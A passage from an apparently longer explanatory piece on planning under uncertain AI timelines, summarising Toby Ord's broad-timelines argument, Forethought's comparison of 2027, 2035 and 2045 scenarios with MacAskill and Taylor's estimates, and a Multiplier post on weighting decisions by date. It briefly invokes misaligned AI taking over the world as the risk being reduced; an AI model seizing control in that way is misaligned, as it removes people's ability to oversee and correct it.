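Toby Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates when AI might arrive, instead of arguing about whether it will be early or late. In *Broad Timelines*, he gave an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for transformative AI, with a middle estimate of 2038. By transformative AI he meant AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was already doubling the rate of scientific progress. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, had an 80% range at the time of 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts.

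Ord compares governments to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot simply believe the experts who expect it to erupt later. The town needs an evacuation plan, because it would have no time to build defences if the volcano erupted within a year. But if the town only plans an evacuation, it would waste the years it may have to build earthworks that divert the lava. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise warns decision-makers against waiting for experts to agree, since they may disagree until events settle the question.

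Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for early AI, but he advises people who already work on AI safety not to neglect slower projects. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, a result he could never have achieved by only donating his own money. He argues that an option that takes five to ten years to pay off may still be the best one, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

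During 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, which strengthens the case for quick projects. But even with a 50% chance that AI arrives before a slow project produces results, the slow project is better than a quick one if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a different argument against concentrating on early AI. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so the value of this work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of the future without a takeover. MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimated the value of that future separately, on a scale where 1 means the best future is certain.

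| AI research automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor think a handful of people are more likely to seize power if AI arrives in 2027. If it arrives in 2045, they think China is more likely to lead, and they expect power to be more concentrated under Chinese leadership. By their figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They wrote that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so the principle matters more than the numbers.

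They also expect a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff, because AI companies will probably automate the fastest feedback loops first. If they are right, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together, and the first row of the four-case table deserves even more weight. Sam Altman argued for the opposite link, as described earlier, so the question is unsettled.

*Timelines to what?*, a post from the philanthropy newsletter Multiplier, shows how much the choice of weights can affect a decision. It starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. It then triples the weight of decisions before 2029, because few people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see what would help, and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to one-third.

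| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The post applies this to somebody deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the extra weights, the degree scores slightly higher, with 1.4 × 45 = 63 points to 60. With them, starting work at once scores higher, with 87 points to about 60. The weights of 3 and 1/3 come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they could be completely wrong. But the early weight doesn't have to be as high as 3, because starting work at once is better if decisions before 2029 deserve more than about 1.2 times the weight of those in the following eight years.

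As a simple compromise, Delaney suggests planning for a date that leaves a 30% chance of AI arriving earlier. One reason to lean towards early dates is that people who prepare for early AI can change their plans if it arrives late, while people who prepare for late AI may have no time to change theirs if it arrives early. Some slow projects, such as building a movement or a new research field, are an exception because nobody can rush them at the end.

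These arguments favour different kinds of work:

| AI research fully automated by about | Work that gains most |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Technical research by people who already know the field, detailed plans that use existing techniques, and policy work inside AI companies |
| 2035 | Large-scale funding, new organisations and training for new researchers |
| 2045 | Recruiting students, building AI safety research in China, and work on how to make the future go well if people keep control |

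Forethought thinks experienced researchers should mostly prepare for the early case, because they can start immediately and money is less scarce than talent. Donors with billions to spend may do more good in the middle case, since organisations need time before they can use that much money well. Delaney adds that work on American government policy is useful at almost any date.

Each person does not have to prepare for every possibility. An employee of a leading AI company can do a lot about a takeoff that begins next year, while a school pupil can do almost nothing. But if takeoff begins in 2045, the pupil might hold a senior government post by then. The two can therefore be right to prepare for different dates even if they agree exactly on when AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be.
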